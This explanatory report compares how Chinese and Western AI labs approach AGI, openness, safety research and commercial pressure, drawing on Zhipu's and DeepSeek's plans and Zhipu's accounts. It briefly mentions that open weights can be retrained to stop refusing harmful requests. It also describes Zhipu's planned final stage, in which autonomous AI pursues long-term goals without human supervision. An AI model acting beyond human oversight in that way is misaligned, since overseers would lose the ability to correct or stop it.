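# How Chinese and Western AI labs differ on AGI strategy, safety research, openness and commercial pressure

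## The companies compared and the kinds of evidence about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. About a dozen companies in the United States, China and Europe build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of them say they aim to build AGI. The leading Chinese labs are Zhipu (brand name Z.ai), DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance and MiniMax. The leading Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Both groups train large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, code and carry out tasks. The two groups pay for this work in different ways, give away different amounts of it and operate under different laws. These differences affect what the United States and China could realistically agree on if they tried to coordinate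 on safety.

Companies and reporters use the term AGI loosely. In June 2026, Semafor reported that DeepSeek and Zhipu were both raising their spending in pursuit of AGI, which it defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities. That definition is closer to superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. A frontier model only has to be a general-purpose model at or near the highest ability reached so far.

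### Open and closed models

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a paid programming interface (API).

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, examined Zhipu's model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that staff downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own servers. Zhipu therefore could not see CAISI's questions, cut off its access or withdraw the model. To test the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same study, staff had to send their questions to a cloud service. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase also use Chinese models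 on locally hosted servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

The same freedom makes misuse harder to prevent, as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users and patch its safeguards. It permanently loses those options once the weights are public, and anyone who has the files can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

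Releasing a model's weights also doesn't make it fully open. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Users who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for it lists 64 or more AI chips.

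Because nobody can undo an open release, some developers use staged release, giving access in steps with checks in between. Several companies also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for which safeguards a model must have, depending on its dangerous abilities. To apply these rules, a company needs dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some frameworks also cover loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Research on that danger includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

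### The twelve companies

Zhipu has an unusually full public record for a Chinese lab. Researchers from a Tsinghua University laboratory founded it in Beijing in 2019, and it has released models in its GLM series since March 2021. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, so it has to publish accounts. According to CAISI, it was the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its flagship, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the weights under an MIT licence after two weeks of safety testing with outside partners. The licence lets anyone use, alter and resell the model.

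DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, shocked investors so badly that the chip maker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek's current models are the V4 family, and the weights of V4 Pro are public. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, returned to China from the United States, and the company's investors include Alibaba. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was one of the largest open-weight models ever (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). It has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

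Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. In the summer of 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and NDTV reported that it planned to release that model's weights too. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, offers the chatbot Doubao as its own service. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Doubao's monthly users at about 380 million. MiniMax is a Shanghai startup whose M2.7 model has customers among cost-conscious American firms.

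On the Western side, OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit, and Microsoft is a major backer. Its flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company went public in November 2026. It makes the Claude models, and Claude Fable 5.2 is the strongest of these on general release. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes Gemini 4. All three flagships are closed. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, makes the Grok models. Mistral, a French startup, is the only European company of the twelve.

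Chinese labs generally release the weights of their flagship models, and American labs generally do not. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that many Chinese firms release weights along with detailed technical reports, while most top American models are available only through subscriptions and paid interfaces. But there are many exceptions in the model list compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API the following month. Mistral released the weights of Magistral Small but offers only paid access to Mistral Medium 3.

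The companies differ by size at least as much as by nationality. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have tight limits on computing power and concentrate on a single flagship model, whereas Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, can maintain a whole family of models, much as the American giants do. ByteDance has a mass-market app to support its research. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Among the Western labs, xAI has bet heavily on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than a hundred times its figure for Zhipu's GLM-4.6 of the same year, though it labels the Grok estimate speculative.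 Evidence from one company is therefore weak support for a claim about "Chinese labs" or "Western labs", particularly when that company is Zhipu, which is better documented than the other Chinese labs and may not resemble them.

### How far the Chinese models trail

As of December 2026, the best public Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the best public American ones. 80,000 Hours estimates the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months, based mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one scale. In the index's data through December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14.

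A gap in months is the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the American model that scores about the same. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the gap was six months.

This method covers only models that companies have released. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before the public gets them, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. To account for this, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, which would make the gap between the best models, released or not, eight or nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, since outsiders have no good way to measure a model they cannot use.

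Reports in 2026 differed widely on the gap between Chinese and American models. In July, after Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on a test of front-end coding, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the two countries level. The British and American institutes then tested the model on hacking tasks and found it well below the best US systems, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In September Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete. In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), though only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

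Some of this spread reflects real change. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported, and a new release on either side shifts the figure immediately. Much of the spread, though, comes from how the gap is measured. Mozilla was comparing open models with closed ones, which is close to, but not the same as, comparing China with the United States. A difference of a few per cent in scores also doesn't translate into a fixed number of months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests, the best open model was three points behind the leader in Mozilla's September report. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under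 threat as models may fall behind*. Between the two reports, stronger American models had come out and the index had changed its set of tests.

Estimates disagree even for one model and one skill. The US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, placed GLM-5.3 around four months behind on cyber ability, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is longer. It seems reasonable to expect an error of two or three months either way in any of these numbers.

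The American labs' lead is smaller than their advantage in computing power would suggest. ChinaTalk cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. The imbalance between the countries is smaller: about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. On past trends, the think tank estimates, the labs' 16-fold advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the lead being only about half that to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented campaigns to harvest their models' answers for this purpose, and several Chinese labs deny relying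 on the practice. ChinaTalk's author thinks the true benefit of following is larger still, since a follower can also buy older training data cheaply and copy proven methods. Chan gives the Chinese labs more credit, arguing that distillation improves a model only so far and that their published research contains real innovations.

Whether Chinese progress depends heavily on new American models matters for coordination. If it does, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and the United States would risk less by moving first. If it does not, a pause without China would mostly give up the American lead. Tighter US chip rules and stronger defences against distillation may soon test this dependence. Tom's Hardware reported in November that they could widen the gap to nine months.

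### What each kind of evidence can show

No single source settles how these companies differ, and the available evidence fails in different ways.

- Public statements show what a company wants investors, recruits and officials to believe. They are poor evidence of what it has done, and Qian traces much American anxiety about China to people who take stated ambitions for achievements.
- Accounts and prices show who pays and how fast the money goes. Private companies can keep their books shut, and no balance sheet explains why managers made a particular choice about safety.
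- Releases are easy to check, since anyone can download the files and read the licence. The models a company keeps to itself leave no such trace.
- Safety papers show what a lab's researchers worked on and how well. A lab that does this work and keeps it private looks exactly like a lab that does none.
- Outside graders put many companies on one scale, but they depend heavily on disclosure, so a secretive company scores badly whatever its real practice.
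- Tests measure what a model does, whatever its maker claims. They hold for one version in one set-up.
- A single case, such as Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3, lets one follow a decision step by step. It cannot show how typical the decision was.
- Laws and regulations fix what a company must do on paper. Enforcement is a separate matter.
- The diplomatic record shows what the two governments have been willing to discuss or sign, and very little about conduct inside the labs.

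Independent tests of models are the best of these for settling factual disputes. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI tested it on programming tasks that CAISI had written and never published, so that no model could have been trained on them, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu has a financial reason to care about such scores because they directly affect its share price, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out. The problem is not limited to China. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many leading models perform differently under independent checks than in their makers' own reports.

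Independent tests also have limits. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it warns that Zhipu's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards. In the safeguard tests, it left the developers' extra filters on for the American models, as they are for ordinary customers. The tests therefore compare a model without added filters to services that have them. This fairly reflects what users of each can get, but it is a poor guide to how much care each company took in training.

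## What the companies say about the route to AGI

On 11 July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, told staff in an internal letter that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns. "Anything short of the summit is failure," Tang wrote, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Tang named the effort the "Touch High" plan. It covers two years, according to a news report on the brokerage Webull's website.

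Tang defines AGI as the sum total of human intelligence, not the intelligence of one person, and says it should eventually produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity. Zhipu repeated this definition to investors in late August, in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A system could meet the usual definition of AGI without making discoveries of that kind, so Tang's goal is closer to superintelligence. He wrote that machines had already gone from seeing and hearing to beginning to understand and reason, and that AGI was the next step.

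### What the Touch High plan would require

The plan has four parts: long tasks, autonomous agents, self-training and safety governance.

Tang wants models to go from answering questions instantly to running large engineering projects. The main obstacle is that errors accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish a 20-step job correctly about 82 per cent of the time, but a 500-step job less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that runs long projects therefore has to plan, remember what it has done and recover when something breaks. Labs train these skills mostly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires a reliable way to tell what worked, which is why Zhipu started with coding, where it can check whether a program runs.

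Zhipu presents GLM-5.3 as evidence for this approach. The model has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu spent a month giving it more reinforcement learning on long tasks. The share of jobs it completed on a coding test rose by more than 50 per cent. As the company points out, this is close to a controlled experiment. But Zhipu wrote the test, and code is easier to check than most other kinds of work.

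An agent is a model that uses tools, for instance to run programs or edit files. Tang wants agents to become "digital employees" that debate, review one another's code and divide resources among themselves. In its August results, Zhipu places this at the last of five stages: chat, coding, agent, co-work and autonomous AI. At the co-work stage, a professional still reviews the model's output. At the last stage, the model pursues long-term objectives without human supervision, which Zhipu thinks will work only once a model can judge whether its own output is correct. Having agents check each other helps if they make different mistakes, but copies of the same model are likely to make many of the same ones.

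Tang uses "self-training" to mean that models create new knowledge by working with and against each other. Such self-play has produced superhuman players of the board game Go, where the rules determine who won. Research results can't be judged by rules alone. A new theory of physics, for example, has to be tested against measurements that somebody must make. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, raised a similar problem with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Lin said AlphaFold has not transformed drug development by itself because people still have to run the experiments.

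Zhipu already does some of this on a small scale. It filters and checks the output of models working together, then feeds it back into training. An agent running on GLM-5.3 also helped engineers speed up the software that runs GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, on Chinese chips. Zhipu says the agent halved the time needed to develop the low-level routines. Engineers were still in charge of that work, so this is far from "fully" self-training.

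Under safety governance, Tang promised constraints that grow stronger as the models become more capable, although the highest level of Zhipu's ladder removes the human supervisor. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that the letter singled out mechanistic interpretability as a major research direction. This fits the rest of the plan, because if an agent spends weeks on a problem that its developers could not solve themselves, they can't judge it by its answers alone, and it would help to inspect the computations behind them. So far researchers can explain only parts of what a large model does. Because Zhipu releases its weights, its constraints also have to remain effective after users retrain the models.

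### How Zhipu's position changed

In June 2025, a year before the letter, TechNode (2025) reported a talk in which Zhang Fan, Zhipu's chief operating officer, said that the company aligned itself with OpenAI's five levels of AGI. The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that helps with invention) and organisations (AI that does the work of a whole organisation). OpenAI had presented them to its staff in July 2024, when its executives said the company was at the first level and close to the second, according to the newsletter *Finally, a formalized outline of the stages of AGI*.

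Zhipu's ladder of August 2026 also has five steps and starts with chat, but it is a plan for what to sell next as well as a research plan. Zhipu attaches a market to most of the steps, estimating about $100 billion for chat, $500 billion for coding, $5 trillion for co-work and some $30 trillion further off. It warns investors that nobody has independently verified these figures. It adds that if a model can't get past the technical barrier to a step, the business model for that step fails.

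Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, was much more cautious about dates than the July letter might suggest. A September 2025 Reuters report in The Standard quoted him as saying that superintelligence was too vague an idea to put on a timeline. He thought that by 2030 AI might surpass people in one or several respects but would probably still fall far short in many others.

Zhang also has a more modest idea of AGI than Tang. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he said that AGI has no authoritative definition, that Zhipu has its own, and that AGI has been the company's goal since its first day. One workable test, he said, would be whether AI reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. An average person is so far from Einstein that Zhipu could announce AGI by Zhang's test and still be many years from it by Tang's definition.

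In an earlier letter to staff, written on 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, Tang set the goal of becoming a global leader in large language models that year (TMTPost, *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026*, 2026). Tang wrote that the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models, was showing its limits. It handles very long inputs poorly, has weak memory and is hard to update after training. Tang announced a new model, GLM-5, and X-Lab, a unit that would look for alternatives, possibly including new hardware.

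Zhipu told shareholders in the spring of 2026 that "enabling machines to think like humans" had been its only objective since 2019. The phrase comes from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), published under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The announcement also includes a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the upper bound of intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

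Zhipu had claimed AGI as its goal all along, so the July letter was less of a turn than headlines about a "pivot" implied. Tang did not contradict Zhang's doubts about 2030 either, since press accounts of the letter describe a two-year plan but give no date for AGI. But Zhipu did stop borrowing its definition of AGI from OpenAI, and safety, which is missing from TMTPost's account of the January letter, became one of four priorities.

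### DeepSeek's route through continual learning

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors about his route to AGI in a four-hour online meeting in May 2026. Most of the detail comes from a transcript that began circulating in July. Liang has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The article's sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments, which fits a real leak somewhat better than a forgery.

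The transcript is the only source for the technical details, but other reporting supports its main message. The South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* cites a source who said Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at the meeting. Fan and Li reported that he had promised at least one group of investors to keep developing open models on the way to AGI.

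DeepSeek's R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang said the company should now commit fully to a general-purpose agent, starting with coding. He thought everything else depended on continual learning. Today's models have fixed weights after training. They can use information from the current conversation or from saved notes, but they don't build up skill with experience as a new employee does. Liang blamed this for the limits of today's agents. He argued that once a model can keep learning, general intelligence follows fairly easily, whereas building it by hand takes enormous amounts of data and labour.

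He acknowledged that DeepSeek doesn't know how to do this. He said the company had many promising ideas, but neither it nor anyone else had made any of them work.

Liang also described a loop much like Zhipu's, in which DeepSeek's next model is meant first to help the company build the following version faster. He said AI already helped a great deal with this work, but only alongside people. He did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, though he thought progress could become "non-linear" once AI speeds up AI research. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang called world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings, irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence, and he expected self-improving systems to solve robotics last.

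In mid-2026, DeepSeek talked more than any other lab about models that teach themselves, but it still relied on its core researchers to teach them. Liang said that half of those researchers were labelling data, that is, preparing the examples from which the models learn, and that few people worked on continual learning. He saw no conflict, because he thought continual learning needed ideas more than chips or full-time staff, and he may be right.

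### The AGI-Next meeting

Two days after Zhipu's listing, the company and Tsinghua University hosted a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Tang, Lin, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, the owner of WeChat. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an abridged translation of the conference.

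Yang talked mostly about efficiency, both in getting more intelligence out of each token of training data and in handling longer inputs so that agents can work for longer. The previous year's Kimi K2 could already make two or three hundred tool calls in a row. He also made the day's most sweeping case for AGI, which he quoted from a conversation with his own company's model. He argued that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress.

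AGI appealed to Lin because a general agent could solve rare problems, where a user has searched everywhere for help and found nobody who can provide it. He thought an agent working for a long time on a loosely worded task would have to keep learning as it went, and he wanted agents to move eventually from working with files on a computer to working with robots in laboratories.

Yao argued that self-learning had already begun but didn't look dramatic. He said that Claude had written 95 per cent of the code of Anthropic's Claude project, and that the coding company Cursor retrained its models every few hours on fresh user data. He expected gradual change. He also asked what a model would have to do to convince people if a company announced in 2027 that it had taught itself, a question that applies to every roadmap here. He suggested that it might run a profitable trading system or solve a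 scientific problem that had defeated people, but he didn't settle on an answer.

Tang was more confident. He was sure a new paradigm (a basic method as important as today's large-scale training) would emerge in 2026, and named continual learning and memory among the candidates. He hoped Zhipu would find it but said the company might not. If the transcript is genuine, Liang told investors four months later that nobody had solved continual learning.

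The speakers were modest about China's position. Tang said the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies kept most of their best work closed and Chinese labs were releasing open models partly "to make ourselves feel good". Lin thought the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He said American labs could spend much of theirs on next-generation research, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. He put the probability that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20 per cent, and called that very optimistic. Yao thought the chances were quite high, but only if China could make advanced chips and more researchers took on problems that nobody had yet shown to be solvable. He named OpenAI as the company most likely to find the next paradigm.

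### What the American labs say

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas Tang measures AGI by discoveries and Zhang by comparison with the average person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang expressed doubts about 2030 a week later.

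In May 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave a similar date for something less extreme, putting AGI at around 2030 (Blizine, 2026). In August he gave up the day-to-day running of the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the move as a shift towards AGI and away from management. Hassabis wrote in the blog post announcing it that AGI felt "close at hand", according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. His stated purpose is largely scientific, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now leads Google DeepMind.

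Anthropic has made the most specific forecast about AI that builds AI. Its June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic meant AI systems that design, train and improve their successors on their own, with less and less human involvement. Anthropic used the forecast to argue that the leading labs should slow down or temporarily pause.

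### Where they agree and where they differ

Chinese and American labs have very similar technical roadmaps. Zhipu, DeepSeek, Qwen and the American labs all see agents as the current stage, and Tang, Liang and Anthropic all expect AI to take over a growing share of AI development. Liang's "non-linear" progress is much the same process as Anthropic's recursive self-improvement. This should make safety coordination slightly easier, because negotiators would be discussing the same thing. They could, for example, ask companies on both sides how much of their research AI already does.

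Tang and Liang want to close that loop as fast as they can. Anthropic wants to close it too, but has publicly treated the prospect as a reason to slow down. ChinaTalk's analysts noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting.

The silence proves little by itself, since people at a fundraising meeting mostly ask about money and technology. Still, Yang's remark about fear suggests the same conclusion. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua computer scientist who closed the AGI-Next meeting, did raise alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. He questioned whether machines should align with humans at all, because people can be greedy and deceptive, and thought it more important to govern researchers and users than machines. He also told the company leaders present that they might not need to think as far ahead as conscious machines.

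Tang's letter shows that a Chinese lab can make safety part of its AGI strategy. But Tang treats safety as one of the things Zhipu must build to reach AGI, while in Anthropic's report, safety is a reason development might have to pause. A Chinese lab with Tang's view could easily agree to share tests or safety methods and still refuse any limit on how fast it develops AI.

National strategy is more prominent in the Chinese statements. Zhipu told shareholders that it wanted to move from "Made in China" to "Intelligence in China" by exporting tokens, and was offering foreign customers national AI infrastructure. In ChinaTalk's reading, Liang expects China to become the world's low-cost supplier of machine intelligence and speaks of ending its dependence on American chips as a historic mission. A practical reason for this emphasis is that the US government restricts the chips Chinese labs can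 buy, so their technical plans have to include a domestic supply. OpenAI also talks about national competition. In June 2025 it described Zhipu as an extension of Beijing's efforts to spread Chinese AI abroad. Zhang replied that Zhipu was "flattered" and that its expansion was normal business.

The companies also differ on openness, and the Chinese speakers don't all give the same reason for favoring it. Liang made openness part of his pledge to investors. Lin said Qwen released one of its first small models because a junior colleague pointed out that students without much computing power needed something to experiment on to graduate on time.

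Yao, who has worked in both countries, warned against distinguishing too sharply between Chinese and American labs. He thought that American labs might differ more in research culture from one another than from Chinese ones.

### What the speakers stood to gain

According to the report on Webull, Tang's letter came out just after Zhipu had completed a new round of financing and as its first lock-up, a period after a listing during which certain shareholders may not sell, was ending. An ambitious two-year plan gives shareholders a reason to keep their shares. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, had published an "all in" letter about AGI under similar circumstances one day earlier. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reported that Zhipu's market value had briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June and had fallen by nearly half by late August. None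 of this shows that Tang was insincere. An ambitious goal can also help a company keep its staff and hire ambitious researchers.

The American statements deserve the same suspicion. Fudan University's commentary notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days before it called for a slowdown. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close on the same day that Google had to explain the departure of several of its best-known researchers, including Jeff Dean. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google was trying to put a positive spin on the changes.

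Statements are more believable when they go against the speaker's interests or when the speaker has put his own money behind them. Tang had just taken Zhipu public when he said that the American lead might be growing. Liang was asking investors for money when he said that nobody had made continual learning work and that AI companies would never earn windfall profits. He also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, nearly half of the total, which makes it hard to dismiss his interest in AGI as a sales pitch. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) describes products and revenue as secondary outcomes of that research, but Liang told investors that he wanted both AGI and revenue, and that if progress stalled DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models.

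### Which promises can be checked

Zhipu has already kept some of the promises in Tang's January letter. It had released GLM-5 by March. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, has a new architecture that combines two ways of processing long inputs with less computation, the kind of change Tang said the Transformer needed. Zhipu has not achieved global leadership. It claims first place among open models, but the best Chinese models still trail the American ones.

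Of the goals in the July letter, long tasks are the easiest to check, because outsiders can give a model jobs of known length and see which ones it finishes. Liang's promise of openness is even easier to check, because outsiders can see whether the weights are published after each release. Self-training is much harder to check, because every lab can truthfully say that AI helps build its models, and outsiders can't see how much people contributed. Anthropic's forecast has a deadline in mid-2028, but it is hard to check for the same reason. Hassabis's forecast of "around 2030, plus or minus" is hard to test because the date is loose and nobody has settled which definition of AGI to judge it by.

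Tang's commitment to interpretability falls somewhere in between, since serious research costs money and usually produces papers. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 and another 2.13 billion (about $317 million) in the first half of 2026. One per cent of that half-year spending would be about $3 million, enough to pay for a small specialist team. The totals don't show whether Zhipu spends that much, or anything, on interpretability. A separate figure for interpretability spending would settle the question, as would a steady run of published results, though more slowly.

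## What accounts and prices show about commercial pressure

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu spent 2,131 million yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Tang's promise to put AGI research ahead of short-term revenue therefore describes what the company was already doing. Research spending was falling relative to revenue when he made the promise, from seven times revenue in 2024 to just over four times in 2025.

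| Zhipu, million yuan | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 191 | 954 |
| Revenue from cloud services | 48 | 190 | 29 | 825 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 2,958 | 4,718 | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted net loss | 2,466 | 3,182 | 1,752 | 1,964 |

Zhipu lost 144 million yuan on revenue of 57 million in 2022, according to the broker uSMART's summary of its prospectus. Over the next two years, its revenue grew about fivefold and its loss about twentyfold.

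Zhipu's net loss shrank in the first half of 2026 only because the company had listed. Before the listing, its investors could ask for their money back, and any rise in the value of their claims counted as a loss. These losses came to 429 million yuan in the first half of 2025. The claims became ordinary shares in January. The adjusted loss, which excludes losses on these claims and share-based staff pay, grew by 12 per cent.

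Zhipu appears to spend most of its research money on computing. Its pay for all 981 employees came to 482 million yuan in the half-year, less than a quarter of what it spent on research.

### From state customers to programmers

Until 2026 Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO* names Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds among its backers. Their support helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer customised systems to a public cloud. Installed models brought in 74 per cent of revenue in 2025 but only 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest came from Zhipu's cloud platform, where customers pay by the token or by subscription.

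The cloud business is less profitable than installed models, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of 24.6 per cent compared with 37.9 per cent. That is an improvement on a year earlier, when cloud revenue did not cover its direct costs.

Cloud customers can also leave more easily. Shortly before the listing, Zixuan Li, who runs Zhipu's chat and API services, told aiproem in *Z.ai/ Zhipu* that a developer may use Claude one day and switch to Gemini or GPT the next. That was why Zhipu introduced its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers that had more than 242,000 paying developers by the spring. Zhipu has become less dependent on state customers and much more exposed to competition.

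Because its business is growing quickly, Zhipu often quotes a yearly run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço da corrida* (2026) puts the run-rate of Zhipu's model service at 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million) early in the year, up from 500 million yuan three months before. By August the run-rate was $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026).

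If the August figure holds, Zhipu will earn about 900 million yuan a month, nearly as much as it did in the whole first half. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* gives a lower average forecast from analysts, 4.45 billion yuan for 2026, which leaves under 600 million a month for the second half. First-half revenue had just come in about 30 per cent below analysts' estimates, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026).

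### The share price and the money it raised

Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 each in January 2026, which valued the company at $6.6 billion. On 22 June its market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), roughly 500 times the run-rate it had reported in March. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports that the shares rose sharply after GLM-5.2 took second place on a league table for front-end web coding, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The shares peaked in June at HK$2,980.

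By 1 December the shares had fallen to HK$379.20, valuing the company at about HK$185 billion, or $24 billion (*Z.AI Aktie* (2026)). People who bought at the listing had still more than tripled their money, while those who bought at the peak had lost 87 per cent.

Some of these swings mean little. *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock* (2026) notes that investors could freely trade only about 13.5 per cent of the shares after July's share sale. A modest number of buyers or sellers could therefore move the price a long way. But Zhipu did raise money at these prices.

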